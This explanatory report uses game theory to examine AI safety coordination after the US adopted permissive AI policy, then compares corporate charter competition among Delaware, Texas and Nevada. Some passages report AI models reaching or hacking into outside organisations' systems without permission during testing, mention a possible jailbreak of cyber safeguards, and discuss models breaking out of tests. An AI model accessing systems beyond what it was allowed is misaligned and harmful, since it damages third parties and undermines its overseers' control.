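# What happens to AI safety coordination when a major economy chooses permissive rules

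## How one large economy's choice of rules affects everyone else's

Governments regulate artificial intelligence one territory at a time, while the companies that build the most capable systems sell them almost everywhere. AI safety coordination is governments' effort to address this mismatch by agreeing on similar requirements for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), such as testing before release or reporting of accidents. This became harder in January 2025, when the United States, home of most leading developers, turned to voluntary commitments and began to oppose binding safety rules and international regulation.

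Other governments then had to decide whether to keep their own rules strict. Governments had faced similar choices before over company law, shipping, tax, bank safety and pollution, and scholars of those fields developed terms that are useful here. A jurisdiction is a territory with its own power to make and enforce rules, such as a country, the European Union or an American state. Defection, a term from game theory, means that a jurisdiction rejects or abandons rules that others keep. The term implies no blame, and a government can have legitimate reasons to defect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists several drawbacks of coordination, including lost sovereignty, less room to experiment with different rules, and long negotiations between countries that want different things.

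Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a business so that it falls under the laxest rules available. Sometimes this requires relocating, but often a change of paperwork is enough.

Three things can happen after a large economy defects. In a race to the bottom, jurisdictions loosen their rules one after another to keep or attract business, until all have laxer rules than they would like. In a ratchet upward, strict rules spread beyond the jurisdiction that made them and prove hard to reverse. The best-known version is the Brussels Effect, the spread of EU rules abroad. For example, Apple gave iPhones a USB-C socket worldwide after the EU required one in Europe. In fragmentation, the rules stay different, and companies make separate products or leave some markets, or countries form separate blocs. Google and Meta left China because they did not want to meet its requirements.

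### The governments' problem

Suppose two governments of similar size each choose strict or lax safety rules. Higher numbers are better, and each cell gives government A's payoff first.

| | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A lax** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two governments, A and B, each choose strict or lax rules. If both are strict, each gets a payoff of 3, because both are safer and neither loses business to the other. If only one is lax, it gets 4, because it attracts firms and still enjoys some of the safety its neighbour's rules provide, while the neighbour gets 0. If both are lax, each gets 1. A does better by being lax whether B is strict (4 rather than 3) or lax (1 rather than 0), and the same is true for B, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Radaelli (2004) uses in *The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition*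 to explain the race to the bottom.

The problem changes if each government imposes a market access condition, a rule that anyone selling in its territory must meet, wherever the seller is based. Firms in the lax country can then no longer undercut the strict country's firms in their home market. This lowers one payoff, the value of being the only lax country, to 2.

| | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
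| **A strict** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A lax** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is now an assurance game, in which A does better by staying strict if B is strict (3 against 2) and by being lax if B is lax (1 against 0). With these payoffs, A should stay strict whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. But if B is a large economy that has already announced lax rules, A no longer has to guess, and its best reply is again to be lax.

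Which game countries face depends on the kind of rule and on what trade law allows. Holzinger (2003), in *Common Goods, Matrix Games and Institutional Response*, modeled environmental standards with two countries, only one of which wanted strict standards for its own sake. When free trade rules required each country to admit the other's goods, she found a prisoner's dilemma. When countries could reject products that failed their standards, she found an assurance game and a race to the top, provided that the gain from selling one product across an undivided market outweighed the net cost or benefit of the stricter rule. When countries could block imports because of how the factory that made them operated, each kept its own preferred standard and the market split. But she thought such barriers nearly impossible in practice, since border inspectors cannot see how a foreign factory works.

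Researchers disagree about which game describes AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) treats AI governance as a prisoner's dilemma, though its case that a country gains by breaking a safety agreement whatever others do rests on informal arguments. It also cites Katzke and Futerman, who hold that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each country does best to hold back if everyone else does. The disagreement depends on whether a country that raced ahead while everyone else held back would do better than if it had held back too. Someone who expects the winner to control a powerful tool will say yes, while someone who expects the winner to lose control of it and suffer along with everyone else will say no.

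Two-player payoff tables also exaggerate what one defector can do. Genschel and Plümper's *Regulatory Competition and International Cooperation* (1997) covers many governments at once, plotting the payoffs from joining the strict group and from staying outside it against the number of governments already in. Their threshold, k, is the size of the smallest group whose members do at least as well as they would if nobody cooperated. If k is small, willing governments can start without the holdouts.

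Whether the group keeps growing then depends on how the payoffs from joining and staying out change as it expands. If the payoff from joining rises faster, it eventually overtakes the payoff from staying out, and the remaining outsiders join voluntarily. If staying out becomes more lucrative with each new member, the group stops growing. Tax havens work this way, since a country that was the only haven would do very well. The same reasoning applies to treaties that lack a major member. For AI, the American choice is decisive only if the remaining governments fall short of k, or if their strictness makes the American position steadily more profitable.

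### The firm's problem

Firms decide how far a government's rules have effect beyond its borders. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) describes how a multinational facing tighter rules in one market must decide whether to stay there and, if it stays, whether to sell one product everywhere or two different ones.

A hypothetical firm earns 18 in a lax market and 12 in a strict one. Meeting the strict rules costs 5. If the firm sells the strict version worldwide, it loses another 4 because some customers in the lax market prefer the lax version. Building and maintaining a separate version costs d. The firm therefore nets 18 + 12 − 5 − 4 = 21 by selling one strict version everywhere, 25 − d by selling two versions, and 18 by leaving the strict market.

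| | Compliance 5, d = 6 | Compliance 5, d = 2 | Compliance 15, d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict version worldwide | **21** | 21 | 11 |
| Two versions | 19 | **23** | 13 |
| Leave the strict market | 18 | 18 | **18** |

When maintaining two versions of the product is expensive (d = 6), the firm applies the strict rules everywhere, without any other government having to act. When it is cheaper (d = 2), the firm builds two versions, and people in the lax market get none of the protection. If compliance costs 15, the firm leaves the strict market. Domestic pressure to loosen the rules usually begins then, because the strict government has lost the product.

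The firm sells one version everywhere when d is above 4, the amount it loses by giving the strict version to customers whose governments don't require it, and two versions when d is below 4. Some AI rules raise d well above 4 and others do not. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that a developer may have to split its product early in development and then run two sets of technology in parallel, which is expensive. A label telling users that they are talking to a machine costs little to switch on in one territory and off in another. A rule about how a company trains its model should therefore spread further beyond the territory that adopts it than a rule about what appears on the screen.

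The size of the lax market also matters, so a large economy's choice of permissive rules affects firms differently from a small one's. Suppose the lax market doubles to 36 and the loss from selling the strict version there doubles to 8, while d stays at 6 and compliance at 5. The firm now earns 37 by selling two versions, 36 by leaving the strict market, and 35 by selling the strict version worldwide. The strict market's rules are the same as in the first column, but the firm now follows them only in that market, and it would earn only 1 less by leaving.

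### Arbitrage against fragmentation

The table omits a firm's option to move the regulated activity elsewhere and keep selling to the strict market. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) give the example of Google Books in *AI regulation*. Google scanned the books in the United States, where fair use protected the scanning and European copyright law did not apply, and European readers could still use the service. In the worked example, such a firm would keep 30 minus the cost of moving. With d = 2, this is the firm's best choice if moving costs less than 7.

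A government can respond by applying its rules to activity abroad. American and European competition authorities did this when they began to prosecute foreign cartels that raised prices at home. The EU's AI Act can similarly cover a provider located anywhere if its system affects the EU market. A firm then can't escape the rules by moving, but if many governments do this, it faces overlapping and sometimes contradictory duties. It has to pay lawyers to interpret each set of rules, adapt its product to each market, and perhaps give up the advantages of having all its users on one service. Lancieri and his co-authors describe all of these as lost economies of scale.

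Their argument centres on a trade-off in which rules that stop at the border invite arbitrage, while rules that reach across it bring fragmentation. The outcome depends, they argue, on how far governments' preferences diverge and how much scale matters to the industry. If scale matters little, many local regimes can coexist with some leakage between them, as consumer protection rules do. If division is costly and preferences are close enough, governments negotiate common rules, or companies adopt the strictest standard themselves. If preferences are strong and opposed, countries end up with separate national systems whatever the expense.

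For AI, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold expect mostly fragmentation, with occasional bursts of cooperation inside blocs of friendly countries. Governments see leadership in AI as a matter of sovereignty and national security, so they will accept worse or more expensive models in return for control. Dividing AI also harms users less than dividing a social network, which people use to reach others elsewhere. But training large models requires scale, which gives allies a reason to align their rules. In a shorter article, the three applied the model to President Trump's Executive Order 14179 of January 2025. They read it as inviting companies to shift operations to the United States, making it more costly for other countries to keep strict rules.

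The forecast is plausible but stylised. The authors did not measure the gains from arbitrage or the losses of scale, and their examples illustrate the outcomes without showing how common each is. They cite Apple and Meta holding back AI products from Europe, which fits fragmentation, but they also treat such moves as threats meant to soften the rules. If the threats work, the result is closer to a race to the bottom, which the authors name as a risk. They say they would be proved wrong by a growing international consensus that AI threatens humanity, if it were strong enough to support safeguards like those on nuclear weapons.

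### Four questions for every case

Races to the bottom are rarer than the first payoff table suggests. In *Regulatory Races*, Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) surveyed research on labour, the environment, corporate governance and banking. They argue that a race needs firms that move in response to rules and governments that set rules to influence those moves, and they found both together only in rare circumstances. Rules much more often stayed different, and when they did converge, the cause was usually deliberate harmonisation or imitation. Radaelli reports similar findings, and that labour costs, market access and local opposition to new plants matter more than regulation when firms choose a site. The numbers above therefore depend on the particular case, and four factors change them most.

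A lax jurisdiction can easily attract firms that can switch rules by filing a form while their staff and customers stay put. It is harder to attract a firm that would have to move a factory. AI falls somewhere in between, since a developer can move a training run more easily than it can move its customers. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but Lancieri and colleagues note that it is an open question whether EU copyright law covers training done outside the EU.

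Harm at home reduces the payoff of 4 that a government hopes to earn by being the only one with lax rules, and it draws complaints from voters, while harm abroad has neither effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that an AI system may cause harm outside the country where its developer built or trained it, which weakens the home government's motive to prevent that harm.

Strict jurisdictions can usually withhold access to customers, and sometimes entry to a port or permission to run a bank branch. In the worked example, the strict market was worth 12, and with d = 2 the firm would stay only while compliance cost less than 10. This limits the strict government's leverage, because the firm will withdraw if the rules cost it more. The government also has to be able to check compliance. Holzinger's problem with foreign factories applies here, because a regulator can test a model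 that a company offers for sale far more easily than it can see how the company guarded that model during training.

Finally, the United States has many ways to retaliate against stricter governments, while a small flag state or tax haven has few. In July 2026 President Trump promised new tariffs on the EU over a US$1 billion fine on Google, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trump vows fresh tariffs on EU* (2026). He also announced an investigation into what he called unfair fines on American technology companies, which CBS News covered in *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). If retaliation takes 2 from a government that is strict alone, its payoff in the second table falls from 0 to −2. A government must then be more than 75% sure that the other side will be strict before strictness is worth the risk, compared with more than 50% without retaliation.

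## The United States' turn to permissive AI policy since January 2025

The United States had few federal safety rules for frontier AI even before 2025. Congress had passed no general AI safety law, so the main requirements came from an executive order, a president's instruction to federal agencies that any later president can cancel. President Biden's October 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, required companies training the largest models to report their plans to the government and share the results of their safety tests.

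President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, an online copy of part of the US Code. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which the Federal Register published as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump told his advisers to find every agency action under Biden's order that might obstruct this policy, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind those actions. Agencies that couldn't finish quickly had to grant all available exemptions in the meantime. The budget office got 60 days to revise two memoranda, and the advisers got 180 days to write an action plan. Executive Order 14179 mentions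 safety only in the title of Biden's order.

The following month, governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, where Vice President Vance told them that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (quoted in Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). The United States and the United Kingdom then declined to sign the closing statement, which about sixty countries, including China, endorsed. The statement set out principles and created no duties, so signing would have required very little of the United States. It was also mostly about inclusiveness and sustainability, so the refusal is weak evidence of how the administration would treat an agreement on testing dangerous models.

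The White House published its AI action plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), in July 2025. Trump's opening statement called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. In December he signed Executive Order 14365, aimed at state AI laws. By September 2026 he was calling for AI to be left "exactly where it is". Gold (2026) argued in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that even the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, took a different view.

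Trump made his bluntest statement on international AI rules in November 2026, at a meeting in Shenzhen of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation, a forum of 21 economies that includes China. He told the other leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and "won't allow that to happen". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) also gives his usual reason, that international governance could hold the country back in its race with China. He left room for national control, saying in the same speech that "we have to be very careful in managing those bad elements".

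The meaning of "won't allow" is unclear. If Trump meant only that the United States would stay out of agreements, other governments could cooperate without it, provided enough of them joined to make cooperation worthwhile. If he meant that he would obstruct agreements among others, governments with strict AI rules would also have to expect retaliation. His tariff threats over the EU's fine on Google make obstruction a realistic possibility.

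### Voluntary review, then an order to withdraw two models

Trump's next order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, set up a voluntary review of models before release. He signed it on 2 June 2026, and the White House published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of a model's hacking ability to decide whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for this decision while the model is still under development. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government. Trump included a clause that bars reading the review as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

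*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, compared the signed order with a rejected draft from May. The draft gave the government up to 90 days for its review, while some industry officials had pushed for 14. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) described the signed order as completing a full circle in 17 months. That is only loosely true, because Biden's reporting duty was compulsory and covered more than hacking.

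Ten days later the Commerce Department took a much stricter step, ordering Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The order relied on export controls, the licensing rules that the government had until then applied to the chips that train AI models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that the government cited a possible jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, as Sobhan (2026) noted in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's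 advanced AI models*.

The government backed down in stages. After two weeks it let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive* (2026) reports that the order ended on 30 June, 18 days after it began. By then Anthropic had agreed to steps meant to limit abuse of Fable 5's hacking abilities, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had restored access worldwide by 1 July. Meanwhile the government had asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

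These events show that American policy is only partly permissive. The federal government has no standing safety rules that a developer must meet before release, yet it forced a company to withdraw its best products within a day. It never published the directive it used (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026). Nextgov/FCW found that people in AI and cybersecurity couldn't tell what made these two models uniquely risky. Without knowing that, other developers couldn't work out how to avoid the same treatment. Executives at frontier companies told Politico that this ad hoc approach was more damaging than anything Biden had proposed, according to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). Some of them had backed Trump because he promised to leave the technology alone.

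Other governments can copy even a strict public rule, recognise it as equivalent to their own, or negotiate over it, but they can do none of these with an unpublished letter. This order also put much of the burden on foreign customers. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that it led governments and businesses abroad to treat dependence on American AI as a risk. They note that the Chinese lab Z.ai released a downloadable model the next day and that Rio de Janeiro's city government and a Japanese lab announced their own models soon afterwards, and they see all three announcements as responses to the order. But capable models take much longer than that to train, so the order can at most have changed when and how these developers presented nearly finished work. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had built national models on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, before the order was issued.

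### The White House Accord

In the months before September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. The administration responded with a pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September. Trump also ordered agencies that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which also describes the accord. At the time, Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

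*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of controls but set no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates, which came on 3 December after the companies met the administration's AI task force.

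| What the companies agreed to in September | Dates they agreed to in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
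| An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

Alignment here means whether a model does what its developers intend. The companies also promised to make sure their models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways, and to meet regularly to agree on standards.

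These measures are not law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. By contrast, the EU can fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaking its rules, according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026). The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility". One of the task force's jobs is to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

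The timetable has weak points. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company must hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, and because those standards are internal, the auditor will check the company against targets that the company chose. The auditor's findings go to the company's own board. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim" to hold the board meeting.

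Still, the shared dates weaken one reason for a developer to skip safety work, which is the expectation that its rivals will skip theirs. Six competitors acting on the same day have less to fear than one company acting alone. But no one can penalise a company that drops out, and the accord doesn't cover developers that never signed, such as Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese lab.

### The administration's case

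The administration's argument starts with China. In Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump wrote that AI leadership will promote American security and "dominance across many domains". Vance gave a reason to care who leads when he said in Paris that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their militaries, capture foreign data and spread propaganda. If such a regime built the most capable systems first, American safety rules wouldn't apply to those systems and would protect hardly anyone. A president who believes this faces the prisoner's dilemma from the first payoff table, with a rival who has already chosen lax rules, so the best reply is to choose lax rules too.

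Complying with safety rules takes money and engineers, but in a race the delay matters more. A three-month test uses up three months of a developer's lead every time it releases a model. Heavy rules may also protect established companies, because a large company can spread its legal costs over many customers and a start-up can't. In the June 2026 order, Trump credited the growth in AI investment to "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had imposed.

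The administration also worries about writing rules too early, as Vance's remark about killing an industry "just as it's taking off" shows. A defender of the policy might argue that legislators can easily guess wrong about which dangers will matter in three years, and that a rule against the wrong danger keeps costing money long after everyone has noticed the mistake. On this view, waiting is less risky than it looks because the government can step in within days if a real danger appears, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic. Companies can meanwhile try out controls under the accord, and Congress can turn the ones that work into law.

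Even Graylin and Rosenwasser, who want more regulation, agree that heavy-handed rules can freeze a fast-moving field and entrench incumbents. They cite Europe's shortage of frontier companies as a warning, but note that European firms also had less venture capital.

Other parts of the argument have less support. China regulates its own AI developers, though Graylin and Rosenwasser write that many in Washington assume it won't. It has had binding rules on recommendation algorithms since 2021 and on generative AI since 2023. Every AI service open to the public must pass a security assessment and file with the country's internet regulator before launch, and developers had filed more than 700 large models by the end of 2025. So review before release can coexist with a fast-growing industry. But these rules don't show that China would slow its most advanced research, because they cover public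 services and are partly meant to control political content.

The claim about investment is also hard to believe. Trump gave no figures in the order, and spending on AI was rising steeply before he took office. Better evidence that delay is expensive is that some companies fought to cut the review from 90 days to 14. But the administration's own export order, issued without warning, kept Anthropic's best models from most customers for 18 days.

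### Abiri's reply

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, takes the AI race between countries as given and asks whether dropping safeguards helps a country win it. He calls the belief that it does the "Regulation Sacrifice", and argues that it assumes a lead will last, rules slow innovation, and speed makes a country safer.

Abiri argues that if an advantage disappears in months, it makes no sense to give up permanent safety for temporary speed. He cites the gap between American and Chinese AI systems, which shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. The figures come from a leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two answers.

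The measurement covers the thirteen months to February 2025, nearly all of which fell while Biden's order was in force. It shows that American leads were short under light regulation, but not whether dropping the remaining rules would have made them longer. The administration can also cite the narrow gap in its favor, because a delay is more likely to erase a small lead. The two sides disagree about how much a lead of a few months is worth. If AI systems become good enough to speed up the building of their successors, a few months could grow into a lasting advantage. Otherwise, rivals will catch up and the United States will have given up safeguards for no lasting gain. Neither side yet has evidence that could decide this.

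On innovation, Abiri says that companies report smoother development under well-designed rules, and that environmental standards helped create the carmakers Tesla and BYD. Two successful companies can't show how strict rules affect a whole industry. He has firmer support in a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, who found that environmental regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. This evidence applies only partly to AI, though, because limiting a factory's emissions is quite different from regulating when a company may release a model.

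Abiri's argument about safety has the largest consequences for coordination. He expects a country that deregulates to face the resulting risks itself, starting with cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation, then AI that helps small groups trying to make biological weapons, and finally systems that nobody can control. Events have since supported part of his near-term forecast. In June 2026 the US government decided that a possible failure of one American model's safeguards threatened national security. But when OpenAI's models hacked into other organisations' websites, one target was an Australian government portal, so some of the harm fell abroad, where it puts less pressure on Washington. Abiri's claims about biological weapons and loss of control are forecasts, which he supports with other researchers' forecasts.

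In the first payoff table, each government gained 1 by being lax, whatever the other did. If a government's own lax rules cause harm at home worth more than 1, it does better with strict rules even when its rival is lax. This is Abiri's position in numerical form, and if he is right, the United States should adopt safeguards without waiting for a treaty.

The calculation assumes that American safeguards would prevent the harm, but Abiri's own argument that capabilities spread to rivals within months undermines that assumption. A criminal whom an American model refuses to help could wait and download a foreign model of similar ability. Such harm would reach Americans whether their rules are strict or lax, so it doesn't reduce what the government gains from lax rules. American safeguards would still help against dangers that come from the developer's own systems, such as a model breaking out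 of a test, and would delay other harms by a few months. Longer protection would need China and other governments to require safeguards too.

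## Corporate charters in Delaware, Texas and Nevada

American company law is a textbook case of governments competing through their rules, because a company can choose which state's law governs it. Each state writes its own law on what directors and managers owe to shareholders, including when shareholders can sue over a deal that enriches the person in charge. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a company incorporates (files its charter, or founding document) settles these questions, even if all its offices and customers are elsewhere.

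A company can also switch states later. It usually sets up an empty subsidiary in the new state and merges into it, as Kahan (2023) explains in *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited*. The board must recommend the merger, and holders of a majority of the shares must approve it. Little changes afterwards except the governing law.

States charge companies for incorporation, and the income matters a great deal to a small state. *Vigorous Race or Leisurely Walk* (Bebchuk and Hamdani, 2002) puts Delaware's income from franchise fees at about $600 million in 2001, or $3,000 for each household of four. Taxes and fees on businesses registered in Delaware supplied 26.6% of the state's net revenue in the year to June 2026, according to Newsday's *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026). Delaware took the lead from New Jersey early in the twentieth century,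 after New Jersey adopted rules that put its own companies at a disadvantage.

Charters come close to meeting both of Carruthers and Lamoreaux's conditions for a race to the bottom, because companies can change charters easily and Delaware, at least, writes its law to attract them.

### Managers, shareholders and the share price

The law professor William Cary argued in 1974 that managers choose the state where a company incorporates, so a state that wants fees will write law that suits managers at shareholders' expense. He found recent Delaware court decisions too kind to managers and called the process a "race for the bottom". Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that a company under bad law would have a lower share price and pay more for capital. It would then fail or be taken over, and its managers would lose their jobs. Managers who foresaw this would choose the law that shareholders prefer,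 so states would race to the top. Romano (2014) sides with Winter in *The Market for Corporate Law Redux*.

Suppose a founder owns all of a company and plans to sell half of it on the stock market. Under a law that protects shareholders, the shares are worth 100 in total. Under a lax law, they are worth only 90, but the founder can take private benefits worth 6, such as an inflated salary.

| | Protective law | Lax law |
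|---|---|---|
| Cash from selling half the company | 50 | 45 |
| Value of the half the founder keeps | 50 | 45 |
| Founder's private benefits | 0 | 6 |
| **Founder's total** | **100** | **96** |

The founder chooses the protective law, as Winter predicted, because buyers pay less for shares that come with a bad charter. But the founder's incentives change after the sale. The founder keeps the 50 in cash, and moving to the lax state turns the remaining stake of 50 into 45 plus 6, a gain of 1. The other shareholders lose 5. Their main protection is now the vote on the move, which is weak if the founder controls most of the votes.

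Even Lucian Bebchuk, the best-known modern critic of state competition, expects companies to choose a law that favors managers only if the loss of value isn't too large compared with what the managers gain. In the example, a founder who could extract only 4 would stay put. Bebchuk worries most about defenses against hostile takeovers, because managers may lose their jobs in a takeover. Some of Winter's strongest allies agree with Bebchuk about takeovers, so Kahan thinks the two camps differ mostly in degree.

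### What the studies can distinguish

Economists have looked for the answer in share prices. Romano counts eight studies of how share prices moved when companies announced they were reincorporating in another state, and the average gain was 1.28%. She considers this substantial, since announcements of acquisitions or new products typically move prices by less than 1%. Kahan points out that Bebchuk's theory also predicts a gain, because shareholders have to approve these moves. The studies also can't show how many companies should have moved but didn't because their managers liked the old law.

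Robert Daines compared Delaware companies with similar ones elsewhere, whether or not they had ever changed their state of incorporation. He found that Tobin's q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets, was 5% higher for the Delaware companies between 1981 and 1996. Guhan Subramanian repeated the comparison for 1991 to 2000 and found a gap of 2.8%, which disappeared in the later years. Better companies may prefer Delaware, which would produce a gap even if its law added nothing. Kahan adds that a large Delaware premium would be odd under either theory, because if states were racing in either direction, the others would have caught up.

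Ofer Eldar and Lorenzo Magnolfi studied where existing public companies incorporated, including 607 moves between 1995 and 2013. They found that companies avoided states with strong laws against takeovers, which supports Winter's argument. But earlier studies by Subramanian and by Bebchuk and Alma Cohen had found that companies were more likely to stay in their home state if it had such laws. Kahan doubts that these laws matter much, because a board can usually block a hostile bidder without them.

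Kahan calls the evidence "almost necessarily inconclusive", though it rules out the extreme versions of both theories. Clearly, managers haven't taken everything from shareholders, since American shares are worth a great deal, and companies don't always choose the law that maximises their value. But the moderate versions predict nearly the same behaviour. Companies may also choose Delaware for the quality of its judges or because every corporate lawyer already knows its law, so the choice alone doesn't show that they prefer the content of that law.

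### Whether other states compete at all

Cary and Winter both assumed that many states were competing for charters. Bebchuk and Hamdani found that Delaware attracted about 85% of the companies that incorporated outside their home state. It had 216 such companies from the Fortune 500, while every other state had fewer than ten. Delaware offers a specialised court for company disputes and a long record of decisions. Other states don't try to compete because they would need years to build these, and Delaware could copy any improvement in their law in the meantime.

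Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar also concluded that only Delaware competed seriously, but they attributed this to politics. Most states would collect little extra tax from new charters, and a court like Delaware's would face opposition from lawyers who want to keep jury trials. Romano disagrees with both accounts and argues that states compete defensively, to keep the companies they already have. In 1985 a Delaware court held directors liable for approving a merger without enough information, at a time when insurance for directors was becoming scarce. By 1987, 35 states had reduced directors' liability, and lawmakers in several of them said they wanted to stop local companies from leaving for Delaware.

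If other states didn't compete because Delaware's advantages were too large to overcome, only a large economic shock could dislodge it. If politics had kept them from competing, a rival could appear whenever a state's politics changed, and Texas soon became one.

Nevada had already found a niche. In 2003 it raised its maximum franchise tax from $85 to $11,100, and it offered managers more protection from lawsuits than Delaware did. It attracted 6–7% of the companies that incorporated outside their home state. Michal Barzuza and David Smith later found that Nevada companies had to correct their published accounts more often than other companies, which suggests that lax law attracts poorly run companies or lets companies become poorly run. Larry Ribstein suggested a more favorable explanation, that small companies choose Nevada to avoid the cost of frivolous lawsuits.

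### The Tesla ruling and the scramble that followed

In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla, although shareholders had approved it. Musk held only 21.9% of the shares, but the judge found that he had controlled the negotiations and that the deal had to meet the strictest test of fairness. Musk responded, "Never incorporate your company in the state of Delaware", and Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas that June with 63% of the vote. *Is “DExit” real?* (Hoggatt, Litowitz and Peppers) describes what the three states did next.

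Delaware loosened its law in March 2025, less than 14 months after the ruling, through Senate Bill 21 (SB 21). A shareholder without a majority now needs at least a third of the voting power to count as a controller, so Musk's stake would fall short. SB 21 also protects conflicted deals in court if the company follows set procedures, and it limits which company records shareholders can inspect. State officials said they wanted to protect Delaware's position and its franchise revenue, according to Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended the law for the state. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld SB 21 in February 2026, as Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) reports. The court had already reversed the cancellation of Musk's pay.

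Texas and Nevada passed their own amendments in May 2025. Texas wrote into statute the business judgment rule, under which courts presume that directors acted properly. It also let companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the shares, that shareholders must own before suing on the company's behalf. Texas had opened a specialised Business Court the year before. Nevada made directors and officers liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or knowingly breaking the law.

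All three states loosened their rules within about two months, and at least one did so partly for the money. This is how a race to the bottom would start. It is less clear whether shareholders are worse off, because a defender of SB 21 would argue that the legislature corrected courts that had gone too far. Delaware held firm in one area. In 2025 it required companies to leave shareholders at least one Delaware court for certain claims, which effectively stops a company from forcing all of them into private arbitration. The chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal stock market regulator, said he was "disappointed", according to *The Delaware Paradigm, Part Three* (Chekroun, Bansal and Bansal, 2026). Texas and Nevada have no such requirement.

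Few large public companies have left Delaware. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* counted 33 public companies worth at least $250 million that left between January 2024 and July 2026, and five that moved in. About 3,600 American companies of that size are listed on the main stock exchanges. Twelve of the 33 left in the first half of 2026, eleven of them after the court had upheld SB 21, so the looser law did not stop the departures. Half of those twelve had a shareholder with more than a third of the votes, who could still count as a controller under SB 21. But FirstCash and ArcBest, whose largest shareholder was the fund manager BlackRock, also won votes to leave. At Archer Aviation, a proposal to move to Texas got only 31% support.

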